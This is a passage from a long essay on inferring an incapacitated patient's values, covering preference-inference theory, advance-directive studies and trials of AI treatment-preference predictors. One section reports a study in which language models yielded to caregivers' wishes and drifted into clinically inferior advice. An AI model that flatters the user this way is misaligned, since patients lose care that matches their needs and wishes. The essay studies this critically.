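All of these results assume that the observer knows how well the person pursues her goals. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They model behaviour using a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns wants into actions and contains all of her reasoning, biases and mistakes. Together these produce her policy π, which is what she would do in every situation, so p(R) = π. An observer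 sees only π and has to infer both p and R.

Without further assumptions, any reward function fits any policy, because there is always some planner that connects them. The most striking case reverses the goal. For any planner p, define an opposite planner, −p, which does with a reward whatever p would do with the negative of that reward:

- −p(R) = p(−R), by definition.
- So −p(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R) = π.

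An agent who sensibly pursues R therefore acts exactly like an agent who wants the opposite of R and always chooses the action that serves that want least. When Ruth went back to choir on the Sunday after her throat operation, she may have loved singing, or she may have wanted silence and chosen, as always, the action that served that want least. Observing her in more situations would not show which, because she would act the same way in either case. Her letters would not show it either, because writing is also behaviour.

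Armstrong and Mindermann give a more believable example from poker. A player with a very strong hand calls the bet of an opponent who has been playing very confidently. She should call if she wants his money and trusts the odds. She should also call if she is attracted to him, wants to flatter him by losing, and takes his confidence to mean that he has the one hand that beats hers. The two goals are exact opposites in this situation, but both lead her to call because she judges his cards differently in each case.

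### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists usually choose between explanations of the same data by preferring the simplest, but that rule barely favors "Ruth loves singing" over the story about perversity, even though the first sounds simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann tested the rule with a standard measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a thing. The perverse explanation needs only two more minus signs than the sensible one, so the programs are almost equally long.

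Some useless explanations of Ruth's behaviour are even shorter. One says that she wants nothing and has a built-in disposition to behave as she does. Another says that in each situation she wants to do exactly what she then does. Any explanation, written as a program, has to contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so it can't be much shorter than a program that only lists what she would do. The useless explanations add only a line or two to that list, so they are close to the shortest possible.

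A sensible explanation has to contain more, because it must say which of Ruth's choices were mistakes and how large each mistake was. People disagree about this across cultures, within a culture and even with themselves from one day to the next, so her behaviour alone doesn't provide that information. Armstrong and Mindermann offer this last point as a conjecture, with supporting reasons but no proof. The argument also depends on choosing a reasonable programming language, because someone could make the sensible explanation the shortest by designing a language with the answer built in.

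The result is about explaining a person's choices and does not rule out predicting them. Armstrong and Mindermann assume an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, which is much like knowing all of her conditional preferences. A hospital that knew this about Ruth would still have to decide which of her possible answers to follow. Real hospitals know far less and must apply a few observations to a new case, which requires guessing the patient's goals.

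### Four readings of "no machines"

The people at Ruth's bedside will face a smaller version of this problem. They won't suspect her of perversity, but several ordinary combinations of wants, beliefs and circumstances would have led her to say "no machines". She may have meant it literally, in which case she should not have the ventilator. There are at least four other possibilities, including one involving her daughter, who is her surrogate and is horrified by life support.

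| Why Ruth said it | What it supports now | What else one would expect to find |
|---|---|---|
| She dreaded lasting dependence | A ventilator for a limited time, with a plan to stop if she is unlikely to regain her independence | Patience with short spells of helplessness |
| She falsely believed that nobody comes off a ventilator | A ventilator for as long as her doctors expect it to work | Stories about people who never came off, or a change of mind when someone corrected her |
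| She was deferring to her daughter | Whatever her daughter chooses | The remark mainly when her daughter was there, and similar deference in other matters |
| She was in a passing low mood | Setting the remark aside and relying on her other evidence or, if there is none, on her best interests | Remarks that cluster in a few bad months |

In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the dread belongs to Ruth's reward function, while the false belief and the low mood belong to her planner. Deference makes part of what she wants depend on someone else. More than one reading can also be true at once, since Ruth might have dreaded dependence and falsely believed that going on a ventilator always leads to it.

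Repetition does little to show which explanation is right, just as further training sessions could not show why Daniel attended. If a woman who dreads dependence and a woman with a false belief would both say "no machines" whenever hospitals came up, hearing it ten times does not favour either explanation. Repetition over many years does make low mood a less likely explanation, but it does not help to choose between the others.

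Even Ruth's message that she would go through her throat operation again is weaker evidence than it seemed. It counts against the literal reading but doesn't rule it out, because two days of silence are not the same as a tube in the windpipe. It also fits all four of the other readings, which support different decisions.

Deference poses an unusual problem for substituted judgement. If Ruth wanted to go along with her daughter, the daughter's own view determines the answer, and setting it aside would misrepresent her mother. But a daughter who is horrified by life support might also be too quick to conclude that her mother wanted to defer to her.

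### Answers that depend on the question

Asking people directly can separate readings like these, but the wording of the question also affects the answer. Halpern, Loewenstein and colleagues (2013) studied this with legally valid directives in *Default Options In Advance Directives Influence How Patients Set Goals*. They randomly gave 132 patients, all aged 50 or over with incurable lung disease or cancer in the chest, one of three forms that offered the same options. One form had comfort-focused care already marked, another had life-extending care marked, and the third had nothing marked. Patients could change a marked option by crossing it out and initialing another.

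Among the 94 patients in the main analysis, 77% of those given the comfort form chose comfort as their goal, compared with 61% of those given the unmarked form and 43% of those given the life-extension form. The shares refusing a feeding tube were 54%, 45% and 26%, in the same order. The pattern for ventilators was similar but statistically uncertain. A researcher then telephoned the patients, explained the trick and asked whether they wanted to change anything. Only two reconsidered, and neither changed their choices about care.

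These percentages allow a rough estimate of how much a single tick reveals. If random assignment made the groups alike and nobody chose an option just to defy the form, then 43% of patients would have chosen comfort even with life extension pre-marked, and 23% would not have chosen it even with comfort pre-marked. For the remaining 34%, the choice depended on which option was pre-marked. About 44% (34 out of 77) of those who ended up with comfort on the comfort form would therefore have given a different answer on the life-extension form, so a predictor trained on these ticks would partly learn the effect of the form.

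The sample was small, and more than a quarter of the patients never returned a form. But a larger trial, *Effect of default options in advance directives on hospital-free days* (2020), produced a similar result. Among the 264 seriously ill patients who returned valid directives, 63.5% chose comfort when it was already marked, 49.5% when nothing was marked and 37.5% when life extension was marked. The forms made no detectable difference to time in hospital or the other clinical outcomes. *Structuring healthcare advance directives* also found a large effect among Chinese cancer patients. In that study, 32.6% kept a comfort option that was already marked, while only 16.3% chose it on a comparable form without a mark.

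Halpern and colleagues suggest that many patients have no deep-seated preference about such care and construct one when asked. Their data also fit other explanations. Some patients may have taken the cross as their doctors' advice and followed it because they value expertise. Others may have had a preference too weak to make them cross something out. The telephone calls do not show which explanation is right, since people with no preference and people content to follow advice would both have left their answers alone.

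Wording has a similar effect. Hodges, Stoyanova and Galizzi (2023), in *End-of-Life Preferences*, had 801 people in the UK choose between comfort and longer life on an imaginary form. For half of them, the comfort option began with a sentence about exercising the right to refuse treatment, as British forms do. Both versions described the care identically. The share choosing comfort was 84.1% without the extra sentence and 65.4% with it. The participants were 34 years old on average and most were presumably not facing the decision, so the effect may be smaller among patients who have thought about it.

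In *Older adults' medical preferences for the end of life*, a Swiss survey, most respondents did not want treatment to prolong their lives, yet they wanted resuscitation if their hearts stopped. The researchers suspect that the wording caused this mismatch, because the question about prolonging life described very poor health and the one about resuscitation described no state of health. They also cite Dutch researchers who found a similar mismatch and attributed it to people not knowing the risks of the treatments. So these answers may come from the wording or from ignorance of the risks, and a model that took both at face value would infer a value the respondents don't hold.

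People also change their answers when the question stays the same. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked participants which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Each of up to ten sessions over two weeks had 60 pairs of patients, including six that were repeated every time in a varying layout. In the larger of their two studies, 52 participants answered enough questions to be included in the analysis. They gave their own usual answer more than 99% of the time on pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but departed from it 12% to 14% of the time on the three pairs that divided opinion. Only five never changed an answer on any of the six repeated pairs.

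Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions. Predictions from two models of the same person matched on about 80% of all possible pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. This understates how distinctive people are, because a model of one session had much less data than a model of all a person's sessions. Even for an artificial participant who always followed one fixed rule, the predictions matched on only 89% of pairs. Still, a system that asks a patient only once may record preferences that are particular to that day.

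These participants were judging strangers, and they may be steadier about their own lives. They were most inconsistent when their estimated weights put the two patients close together, roughly as the logistic formula assumes, although the researchers estimated the weights partly from the same answers. The researchers found no sign that haste was the cause, and participants took longer over answers that departed from their usual choice. More thought may not help much with decisions about life support. In *Intuitive vs Deliberative Approaches to Making Decisions About Life Support*, a randomised trial, seriously ill hospital patients encouraged to deliberate gave much the same answers as patients who had to respond on instinct. Their answers may therefore reflect something more settled than a snap reaction, though the trial does not show what.

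### How people manage

People understand each other despite all this, and the philosopher Donald Davidson tried to explain how. He imagined an interpreter who hears a stranger's language for the first time. Which sentences the stranger holds true depends on what her words mean and what she believes, and the interpreter knows neither. Davidson's solution, the principle of charity, is to assume that the speaker is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world. In one of his examples, a man with good eyesight sees a ketch go by and admires the "yawl", which is another kind of two-masted sailing boat. It is more charitable to suppose that he uses the word differently than that he misperceived the boat. Similarly, if Ruth had lived happily with a pacemaker for years, she probably did not mean every machine when she said "machines".

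David Lewis posed the problem more broadly in "Radical Interpretation" (1974). Given all the physical facts about a man called Karl, how could anyone work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean? Lewis proposed several constraints that the answer must jointly satisfy. Karl's beliefs and desires should make sense of what he does. They should also be the ones he ought to have, which in practice means roughly those the interpreters would have had in his place, with his history. Lewis doubted that two quite different interpretations could satisfy every constraint perfectly. He thought such a pair would show that philosophers had missed a constraint.

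A charitable reading immediately rules out the perverse Ruth, because no one in her place would want to be silent and try to achieve that by joining a choir. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people make such judgements and often agree on them. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" about what humans tend to want and what counts as a mistake, and that nobody could have learned these from behaviour alone.

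But charity helps much less with "no machines", because sensible people can dread dependence, misunderstand ventilators, defer to a daughter or feel low. Charity can also mislead if the patient is unusual. An interpreter who asks what she would have wanted in Ruth's place may find the literal reading unbelievable just because she would not mind the tube. Some participants in the dementia survey by Nicholas and colleagues may have made a similar mistake.

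### Narrowing the field

In ordinary life, the reasons people give do the most to narrow the possible readings of their choices and statements. If Ruth had said "no machines, I couldn't bear to end up like my sister", her sister's stroke would suggest that she feared lasting loss. A perverse agent could in principle say the same thing. But if an interpreter assumes that people are mostly sincere, a stated reason can narrow the readings where repetition cannot, because it is much more probable under some readings than under others.

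Follow-up questions work best when the possible readings of a statement predict different answers. An interviewer could have asked Ruth whether she would accept a ventilator for three days if the doctors promised to stop after that. If she dreaded dependence, she would probably have said yes, but if she meant her words literally, she would have said no. If she believed that nobody comes off a ventilator, she might have said that it would never be only three days, and if she was deferring to her daughter, she might have told the interviewer to ask her. *Elderly Adults' Preferences for Life-Sustaining Treatments*, an early study of 50 older adults, suggests what to ask about. The participants wanted the same treatments less when the scenario involved pain, mental rather than physical impairment, or no chance of recovery. The researchers recommend recording how people respond to these features,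 so that others can apply the answers to illnesses that nobody anticipated.

Software can choose such questions automatically, as some chatbot personalisation methods do. However, *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (2024) warns that the benefit depends on the assumptions used to choose the questions. A program that did not allow for deference would never ask about the daughter. Di Palma, De Benedictis and colleagues (2026), in *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making*, argue that a system's inferences must not replace a patient's own account while the patient can take part. They cite a review of 67 studies in which few tools were designed to help patients work out their priorities, and many simply predicted them. Any such interview must also happen while the patient can still answer. Ruth is now too confused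 to do so, so only questions she was asked earlier can help.

Assumptions about how people err further narrow the range of values that could explain a person's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work that infers a person's goals together with specific weaknesses, such as a tendency to plan only a few steps ahead. These assumptions have to match the errors the person makes. A model that treats all mistakes as random slips would take ten repetitions of "no machines" as strong evidence of aversion, even though a single false belief could have produced all ten. More data would only make it more confident. Research on defaults and wording could supply better assumptions. For example, a system that knew which form a patient had completed could give less weight to a preselected option.

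### How much of the limit is special to machines

Armstrong and Mindermann say that their result applies to people as much as to software. Ruth's daughter cannot observe her mother's values directly either. She infers them from what she has observed and from her assumptions about what people are like. If she is right that her mother dreaded dependence, she is right partly because of those assumptions.

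In 2017 the programs in question started with almost no assumptions about human beings, which still made a large practical difference. A language model is trained on an enormous number of explanations that people give of each other, in novels, letters and case notes. It very probably picks up many of the shared assumptions from them, and it is unlikely to conclude that Ruth secretly wanted to be silent. The extreme result is therefore a poor objection to a modern predictor. The remaining objection is that a model's assumptions, like a relative's, may be wrong about this patient, and her own data may not reveal the error.

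A model can repeat this kind of error across many more patients than a relative can. Daughters and sons make different assumptions, so their mistakes differ from family to family. But if many hospitals used one model that read phrases like Ruth's as dread of dependence, it would misread every patient who meant the words literally. Developers can test a model for such tendencies on thousands of invented cases, which isn't possible with a relative. They could also have it list the interpretations that fit, with the decision each one supports, instead of giving a single prediction.

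The daughter has seen things that never reached the archive. A message may record the words "no machines" but not that Ruth said them in the car on the way home from her sister's nursing home, or that she was looking at her daughter to see how she would take it. This gives the daughter more evidence, but the same limit still applies to her. A model could use that evidence too if someone told it, but it would first have to ask when Ruth used to say this and who was with her.

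## What tests of AI systems have found

Researchers have only begun to test whether AI systems can use evidence of this kind. In most tests, they give a system some information about a person, have it predict the person's unseen answers, and count how many it gets right.

### Checking a prediction

Nobody can check a prediction about an unconscious patient by asking her. Earp and colleagues point out that she may have left no record of her view and may die without regaining capacity. If she recovers, her answer may differ from the one she would have given before the illness. Studies of surrogates avoided these problems by asking people who still had capacity about hypothetical illnesses, and studies of AI systems mostly do the same.

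A system that only records stated preferences would fail such a test because it has no stored answer to return. But a high score does not show that a system tracks a patient's values, since Tool A, which predicted refusal for everyone, would also score well wherever most people refuse. Comparing a system's accuracy with and without the person's own data is more informative, as is changing what the person values and checking whether the prediction changes.

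*Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2025) cites a review that sorts AI tools for advance care planning into three kinds: those that extract preferences from records, those that predict who should have a planning conversation and when, and those that help people put their values into words. None of these tasks requires software to predict what a patient would choose.

### Trials with treatment choices

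The most direct evidence comes from a trial of a P4 agent published in August 2026. The agent learned about each patient from medical dilemmas, and the researchers compared it with surrogates in 12 patient-surrogate pairs. The agent predicted the patient's choice correctly 81.7% of the time. Surrogates did so 55.0% of the time on their own and 61.7% with the agent's help.

Those percentages correspond to 49, 33 and 37 correct answers out of 60, which would mean five decisions per pair, though the total could also be a multiple of 60. If all 60 answers were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about 70% to 89% for the agent and 42% to 67% for unaided surrogates. These ranges do not overlap, so the agent's lead is probably not just luck. But the true uncertainty is larger, because five answers from one person are not independent. An agent that misjudges someone may get all five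 wrong, which would move the result by 8 percentage points. The surrogates also did worse than the 68% found in earlier research, so either the dilemmas were unusually hard or these 12 surrogates were unusually inaccurate.

The agent's help raised the surrogates' accuracy by 6.7 percentage points, or four answers in 60, which could easily be chance. If the surrogates saw the agent's predictions, they must have rejected many correct ones, since copying the agent would have made them 81.7% accurate. They had no way of knowing which predictions were correct, so rejecting them may have been reasonable. A hospital could therefore buy an accurate predictor and see little change in the accuracy of its decisions.

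The most interesting result on tracking is that the agent was 15 points more accurate when it had patients' decisions in specific contexts and their free-text comments than when it had only their ratings of values. A rating can show that independence matters a great deal to someone, but not whether a week of dependence would bother her. The gain suggests that the agent was using information about the individual. However, it may have learned how a patient answers one sort of dilemma and applied that pattern to similar ones. That would be more than recording her preferences, but less than tracking her values in an unfamiliar situation.

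NUS Medicine reports a higher figure, 86.7% agreement between participants and an early prototype of its P4, but gives no sample size. The figure's meaning also depends on whether participants chose before seeing the system's suggestion, since the experiments with pre-marked directives showed how readily people accept an option someone else has selected.

The Swiss proof of concept in *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* had a far larger sample than the trial with 12 pairs, and its algorithm was about as accurate as surrogates in earlier studies. *AI help in predicting the patient's will?*, a news item from the Technical University of Munich, reports that the algorithm predicted preferences about treatment after a cardiac arrest as well as or better than the participants' own relatives. This comparison is fairer than one with surrogates in other studies, because the relatives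 were predicting for the same people. But the algorithm learned how answers vary across a population. Most older adults in the Swiss survey described earlier wanted resuscitation, so a tool that always predicted "yes" might also do fairly well on such a question. A better test of sensitivity to individuals would measure how often the algorithm was right about people who disagreed with the majority.

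### Learning from a person's earlier choices

In the Duke University study of kidney transplant choices, much of GPT-4's 80% accuracy may have come from knowing what patients generally want, since almost everyone wants a kidney that lasts longer. Cheng and colleagues report that GPT-4 was right 75.5% of the time after seeing one earlier choice by the patient, 78.2% after three, and 80% after five. The confidence intervals for the lowest and highest scores overlap.

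In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 synthetic patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each synthetic patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, the chance of long-term survival, health limitations and cost. Given 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70% accuracy. In a further experiment, its accuracy was 53% with five examples, little better than chance, and 64% with ten. Additional examples beyond ten helped much less.

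The rise in GPT-4's accuracy from 53% to 64% is some evidence that it was learning about the patient. It might also have been learning how the questions worked, which any patient's answers could have taught it. The researchers could separate these explanations with a simple control, giving the model ten choices by a different patient and checking whether its accuracy rose as much. Cheng and colleagues also found that GPT-4 did better when the two treatments differed more obviously. Most people would choose alike in the easiest of these cases, so a model needs to know little about the individual to predict the choice.

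Both Duke studies used synthetic patients, so tracking a patient only meant recovering a few weights. Dickerson and colleagues gave language models a harder task, using answers from 132 real people. Each person had made 40 choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. The researchers gave the models 20 of a person's choices and asked them to predict the other 20 as if they were that person. For comparison, they fitted two simple statistical models separately to each person's 20 examples.

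| Method | Accuracy without the person's choices | Accuracy with 20 of them |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 58.5% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 59.9% | 61.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 59.9% | 54.4% |
| Decision tree fitted to the person | – | 76.6% |
| Small neural network fitted to the person | – | 82.4% |

Only Gemini 2.5 Pro clearly benefited from the examples, and some models did worse with them. The small network's results show that the examples contained enough information to predict a person's choices well, so the language models were failing to use information they had. These language models are old by the standards of late 2026, and newer ones may learn better from examples.

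The same study gives a rough estimate of how much knowing the individual improves predictions. Networks trained on only 20 decisions by one person were right 82.4% of the time on average. A similar network trained on 3,960 decisions by all 132 people, without being told who made each one, was right 76.6% of the time, though the two sets of test questions were not identical. The study's best language model fine-tuned on everyone's decisions reached 76.7%.

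Although these were choices about strangers, the contrast between the methods is still useful. The small network learned what was distinctive about each person, but it could process only age, drinking and dependants. It could not take into account, for example, that one patient had waited five years longer. A language model could easily interpret that information, but it had not learned enough about the person to predict how the longer wait would affect her choice. Developers could try to combine the two by fitting weights to a patient's choices and using a language model to work out how a new situation bears on them.

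### Simulated people

Some researchers have tried to predict a person's answers on many subjects at once with a model built to respond as that person would, often called a digital twin. The study that drew the most attention to the idea, by Park and colleagues in 2024, based its simulations on interviews. Earp and colleagues cite an interview-based result of about 85%, which they describe as close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks, and take it as a sign that a personalized patient preference predictor (P4) is feasible.

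The 85% appears to be the share of people's answers that the simulation matched, divided by the share that people themselves repeated two weeks later. If people repeat 80% of their answers, a simulation that matches 68% of them scores 0.85 (68/80). Dividing in this way is reasonable because it avoids penalizing a predictor for a person's own inconsistency. But under the same assumption, a surrogate who is right 68% of the time would also score 0.85, so the 85% is not directly comparable with the usual figures for surrogates.

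The ratio also needs a baseline. *Synthetic Personalities* describes a study in which interviews improved only modestly on demographic facts, and Di Cursi and colleagues found no consistent benefit from Facebook posts. The results may differ because an interviewer asks about a person's life, whereas most posts have nothing to do with the questions the model later has to answer.

Neither result shows that a digital twin could make medical decisions. A model might predict someone's views on taxes, religion and trust in neighbours from a few broad attitudes that usually go together. But their decision to accept or refuse a breathing tube may depend on one experience that none of those views reflects.

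### Changing the value while the facts stay the same

*The Value Sensitivity Gap* comes closer to a test of tracking, because it keeps the medical facts constant and changes only what the patient says matters to her. Sanjay Basu, its author, gave four models two cases based on the notes of US care workers. One patient was having chemotherapy and had no primary care doctor, and the other had chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each case had one version with no stated preference and 12 that expressed opposite positions on six matters, such as accepting or avoiding risk. Each model made a recommendation and rated how aggressive that recommendation was, from 1 to 5.

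All four models responded to the statements, with average changes of about 0.5 points for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.6 for GPT-5.2, 0.7 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 1.1 for DeepSeek-R1. Basu describes these changes as 3% to 7% of the maximum, but the maximum is four points, so they are 13% to 27%, which matches the study's own index. Eight of the twelve preferences should move the recommendation in an obvious direction. For example, a patient who wants to avoid risk should get a less aggressive recommendation. DeepSeek-R1's recommendations moved in the expected direction every time, Claude's and GPT-5.2's did 75% of the time, and Gemini's did 62.5% of the time.

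It is hard to say whether changes of this size are too small. A model that starts at 2 can move down by only one point, so dividing its movement by four understates how much it changed. Some statements also should not affect how aggressive the treatment is. The models moved least in response to statements about autonomy, which is sensible if the patient was only asking for more say in the decision. Nobody had established how much a good doctor would change the recommendation in these cases.

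When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 rated its recommendations 3.5 on average, while Claude and Gemini rated theirs 2.0. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the average effect of a patient's statement on any of the models. A hospital's choice of model might therefore influence the recommendation more than the patient's values do. The comparison is uncertain, though, because each model rated its own recommendations, and two models may rate the same recommendation differently.

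Every model acknowledged the patient's values in every version that stated them, even when its recommendation did not change as expected. A line such as "taking into account her fear of dependence" would therefore give Ruth's surrogate no evidence that the fear had influenced the answer. Basu also tried six changes to the instructions for GPT-5.2. Telling it to list the patient's values before reasoning made it slightly less sensitive to them. Telling it to score each treatment against several criteria increased the number of changes in the expected direction from four out of eight to five, too small a difference to mean much.

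The experiment is a pilot that ran each version once. The models received each value as a plain statement, whereas a predictor for Ruth would first have to work out her values from her letters. The experiment also did not test an irrelevant statement, such as a remark about the patient's garden, for comparison. A model's recommendation can shift when the text changes in ways that should not matter, so without that comparison it is unclear how much of the shift was a response to the value itself.

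Dickerson and colleagues asked models to choose between kidney patients in 14 pairs, then repeated the exercise with small changes, such as describing the second patient first. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed its choice in five of the 14 pairs after this swap. The swap did not affect Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it changed its choice in six pairs when the questions came in a different order. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed its choices. Almost all the reversals involved patients with different numbers of dependants, a feature the models treated inconsistently. The models were making their own choices, not predicting anyone else's, but a predictor with the same weakness would be least stable on the questions that are hardest to decide.

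### Whose wishes the model follows

When a patient has lost capacity, someone else is usually the one talking to the software. Mishra, Beniwal and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care*. They wrote 450 cases based on clinical guidelines, in which a relative sought advice about an older parent, a parent about a child, or an owner about an animal. The medical facts stayed the same while the caregiver's wishes and manner varied, and in some versions the caregiver wanted a clinically inferior option. Each conversation could continue for five exchanges.

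The models included GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, all much newer than those in the kidney studies. When the caregiver expressed no preference, all but the smallest model gave appropriate first advice in at least 88% of cases. When the caregiver preferred the inferior option, the share of conversations in which initially good advice turned bad rose by 10.0 to 51.1 percentage points, depending on the model. Of the cases where Claude Sonnet 5 first gave good advice, about 19% went wrong by the fifth exchange when the caregiver asked neutral follow-up questions, and 70.2% when the caregiver wanted the inferior option. In one conversation, it offered unnecessary acid-suppressing medicine for a baby who was spitting up, while still stating its objections.

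The models responded mainly to the caregiver's wish and less to the caregiver's manner. When the caregiver had not asked for anything in particular, emotional pressure, appeals to authority and similar styles added only 2.0 to 6.9 points.

In a second experiment, more relevant to Ruth, Mishra and colleagues presented 112 of the eldercare cases with the same inferior wish coming from either the patient or the patient's adult child. Overall, they found no statistically clear difference in its effect. The models also often gave advice to caregivers without asking what the patient wanted. If Ruth's daughter told such a model that she could not bear to see her mother on a ventilator, the model might give the daughter's wish as much influence as it would have given Ruth's own, so its answers would vary with the values of whoever was typing.

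The study measured whether advice was medically appropriate, not whether it matched the patient's values. A patient with capacity may reasonably choose an option that doctors consider inferior, so yielding to the patient is not always a mistake. Failing to find a difference is also weaker evidence than showing that none exists. An AI model judged most of the conversations, but two medical trainees reviewed 60 and also found more bad advice when the caregiver wanted the inferior option.

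Developers could reduce the problem by labelling each statement with its speaker and instructing the model to treat the daughter's remarks as evidence about Ruth. They would need to test whether the instruction worked, and could do so by leaving Ruth's letters unchanged and varying only what the daughter says about her own wishes. A tool that follows Ruth's wishes should give the same answer each time, unless the letters show that Ruth wanted to defer to her daughter.

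### A test that would decide the matter

A decisive test would change a patient's values and the wording of her file separately, then present the AI with a situation she never discussed. Testers could begin with invented patients, whose files they can write themselves.

Researchers would write pairs of files that use the same words to express different values. For example, both versions of Ruth might say "no machines" equally often, but one writes, "My sister could not bear the tube, but I hardly noticed it," and the other writes, "My sister hardly noticed the tube, but I could not bear it." Because the two sentences contain the same words, a tool that matches or counts phrases cannot tell the women apart. A tool that tracks their values should be more likely to predict that the first would accept a few days on a ventilator.

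The testers would rewrite each file to change the wording but not the patient's values. They might replace "no machines" with "don't keep me going with equipment", translate the letters, or rephrase the doctor's question. They would also insert irrelevant sentences of the same length as the important ones. These changes should barely affect the prediction. Any effect they do have is a measure of background noise, and a change in the patient's values should have a clearly larger effect.

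The new situation should be one in which the obvious cue and the underlying value favour different answers. Suppose Ruth could have an operation on a brain tumour that would extend her life but probably leave her unable to speak. Afterwards she would live at home, needing no machines and little help. If her file contains nothing about brain surgery but a lot about speech, a tool that tracks her values should predict reluctance, while one that had learned only her phrase would predict no objection.

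| Kind of tool | Value changes, wording stays | Wording changes, value stays | New situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns stored phrases | Same answer | May fail to find a match | No answer, or the nearest phrase |
| Predicts from the group | Same answer | Same answer | The group's usual choice |
| Follows whoever is asking | Same answer unless the user's wish changes | Changes with the user's wish | The user's wish |
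| Tracks the patient's values | Answer changes when the decision should | Same answer | The choice her values support |

Some files should contain too little evidence to decide between the possible answers, so that the correct response is to say the question is open. Models may find this difficult. After Dickerson and colleagues fine-tuned their models to allow for indecision, the person had made a definite choice in more than 60% of the cases where the models answered that they were undecided. The models also gave a definite answer in over 75% of the cases where the person was undecided.

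Invented patients have only the values that the testers wrote into their files, so a tool that passed a test on them would still need a trial with real people. Researchers cannot swap a real person's values, but they can look for participants who use the same phrase to mean different things. They might find 50 people who say they want "no machines" and ask each of them whether they would accept three days on a ventilator. The tool, without seeing the answers, would then have to predict who had said yes from their other writing.

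The trial should use the same tool to predict each person's choices separately from her own file, from her demographic details alone, and from the file of someone else of the same age, sex and religion. If the other person's file worked as well as her own, the tool would not be using what is particular to her. This comparison would address Marchegiani's concern that a P4 may just produce population patterns in the patient's style. Surrogates should predict the same answers, and participants should answer again after two weeks to show how consistent they are. If demographic details gave 70% accuracy, the full file gave 80%, and people repeated 86% of their own answers, the full file would have closed 10 points of the 16-point gap between demographic prediction and people's own consistency. The researchers should also report accuracy separately for people who disagree with the majority of their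 group.

Such a trial would have to be much larger than the one with 12 pairs. If each method had its own set of questions, reliably telling 80% accuracy from 70% would take about 290 independent answers per method. Answers from the same person aren't fully independent, so a few hundred participants would be a sensible minimum.

Even then, the participants would be healthy people imagining an illness. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity. Researchers would make predictions using data from before the loss, then compare them with what the patients said shortly before losing capacity and, where possible, after recovering it. If a patient's answers differ, the earlier one is the better target for substituted judgement, as long as the patient understood the situation when giving it.

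## Representing a value and endorsing it

A tool that passed such a trial would carry reliable information about what patients value, but the trial would not show that the tool cared whether Ruth ever sang again. Some critics think this matters because they doubt that anything can track a value it does not hold.

Three people might know how much Ruth loves speech and song. A swindler uses this knowledge to sell her tickets for a choir tour that doesn't exist. A nurse who finds choral music dull brings her a letter board. A friend from the choir loves singing too, and would do a great deal to keep her own voice. All three represent Ruth's value, meaning that they have information about it that they can use in reasoning. The nurse also acts on it, because helping patients communicate is part of the job. Only the friend endorses it, in the sense that singing gives her reasons for her own choices.

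### Value judgements in inverted commas

The philosopher R. M. Hare described something close to the nurse's position in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He held that a sincere value judgement commits the speaker to acting on it. Someone who judges "I ought to refuse this transfusion" must also accept the command "Let me refuse it", and will refuse if able to. But people also use value words without this commitment. An atheist may say that his sister, a Jehovah's Witness, "ought" to refuse blood, meaning only that her faith requires it. Hare called this an "inverted commas" use because the speaker alludes to other people's value judgements without making one.

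Philosophers disagree about whether a sincere value judgement must motivate the person who makes it. Internalists hold that it must, at least if the person is thinking rationally. Externalists hold that motivation comes from a further desire, such as the desire to do what is right, which a person could lack. They point to the amoralist, who judges that an act is wrong and does not care. Internalists usually reply that the amoralist only means that other people call the act "wrong". In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who can name colours reliably with the help of a device. Philosophers can dispute whether that person fully understands what "red" means, so reliable use of moral words does not settle whether the amoralist makes real moral judgements.

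A treatment predictor's job is to say what Ruth cares about. It would be in the blind speaker's position if it had to say what is worth caring about. "Speech matters more to Ruth than comfort" is a statement about Ruth, and neither internalists nor externalists think that believing it must motivate anyone. Calling a tool's output a mere inverted-commas judgement is therefore accurate but not much of a criticism, because substituted judgement requires that kind of judgement.

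Rob Bensinger's essay "The genie knows, but doesn't care" (2013) made a related distinction familiar to AI researchers. It argues that an AI acts on the goals it has, and that understanding what its makers wanted would not by itself change those goals. Bensinger was answering people who thought a highly intelligent AI would be safe because it would understand what its makers meant. Readers have since argued over how far the essay applies to language models, which mostly do act on the intended meaning of their instructions. Its logical point still holds for a hospital tool, which could represent Ruth's values perfectly and yet recommend whatever would free a bed soonest. But the essay does not support the claim that a system must care about a patient's values to know them.

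### The sceptical argument

The critics' doubt can be set out as an argument:

1. To be attuned to a value, one must treat it as a reason.
2. Only someone who endorses a value treats it as a reason.
3. An AI endorses nothing.
4. So an AI can represent a patient's values but cannot be attuned to them.

The swindler makes the first premise plausible. He notices exactly what matters to Ruth and uses it against her, and nobody would call that attunement. For the nurse, Ruth's love of speech counts in favour of fetching the letter board. If this is what "treating it as a reason" means, the premise is reasonable. If it means feeling the pull of singing oneself, the nurse would fail as well, and the premise would already assume most of the conclusion. (Whether attunement also requires feeling something for Ruth is a further question.)

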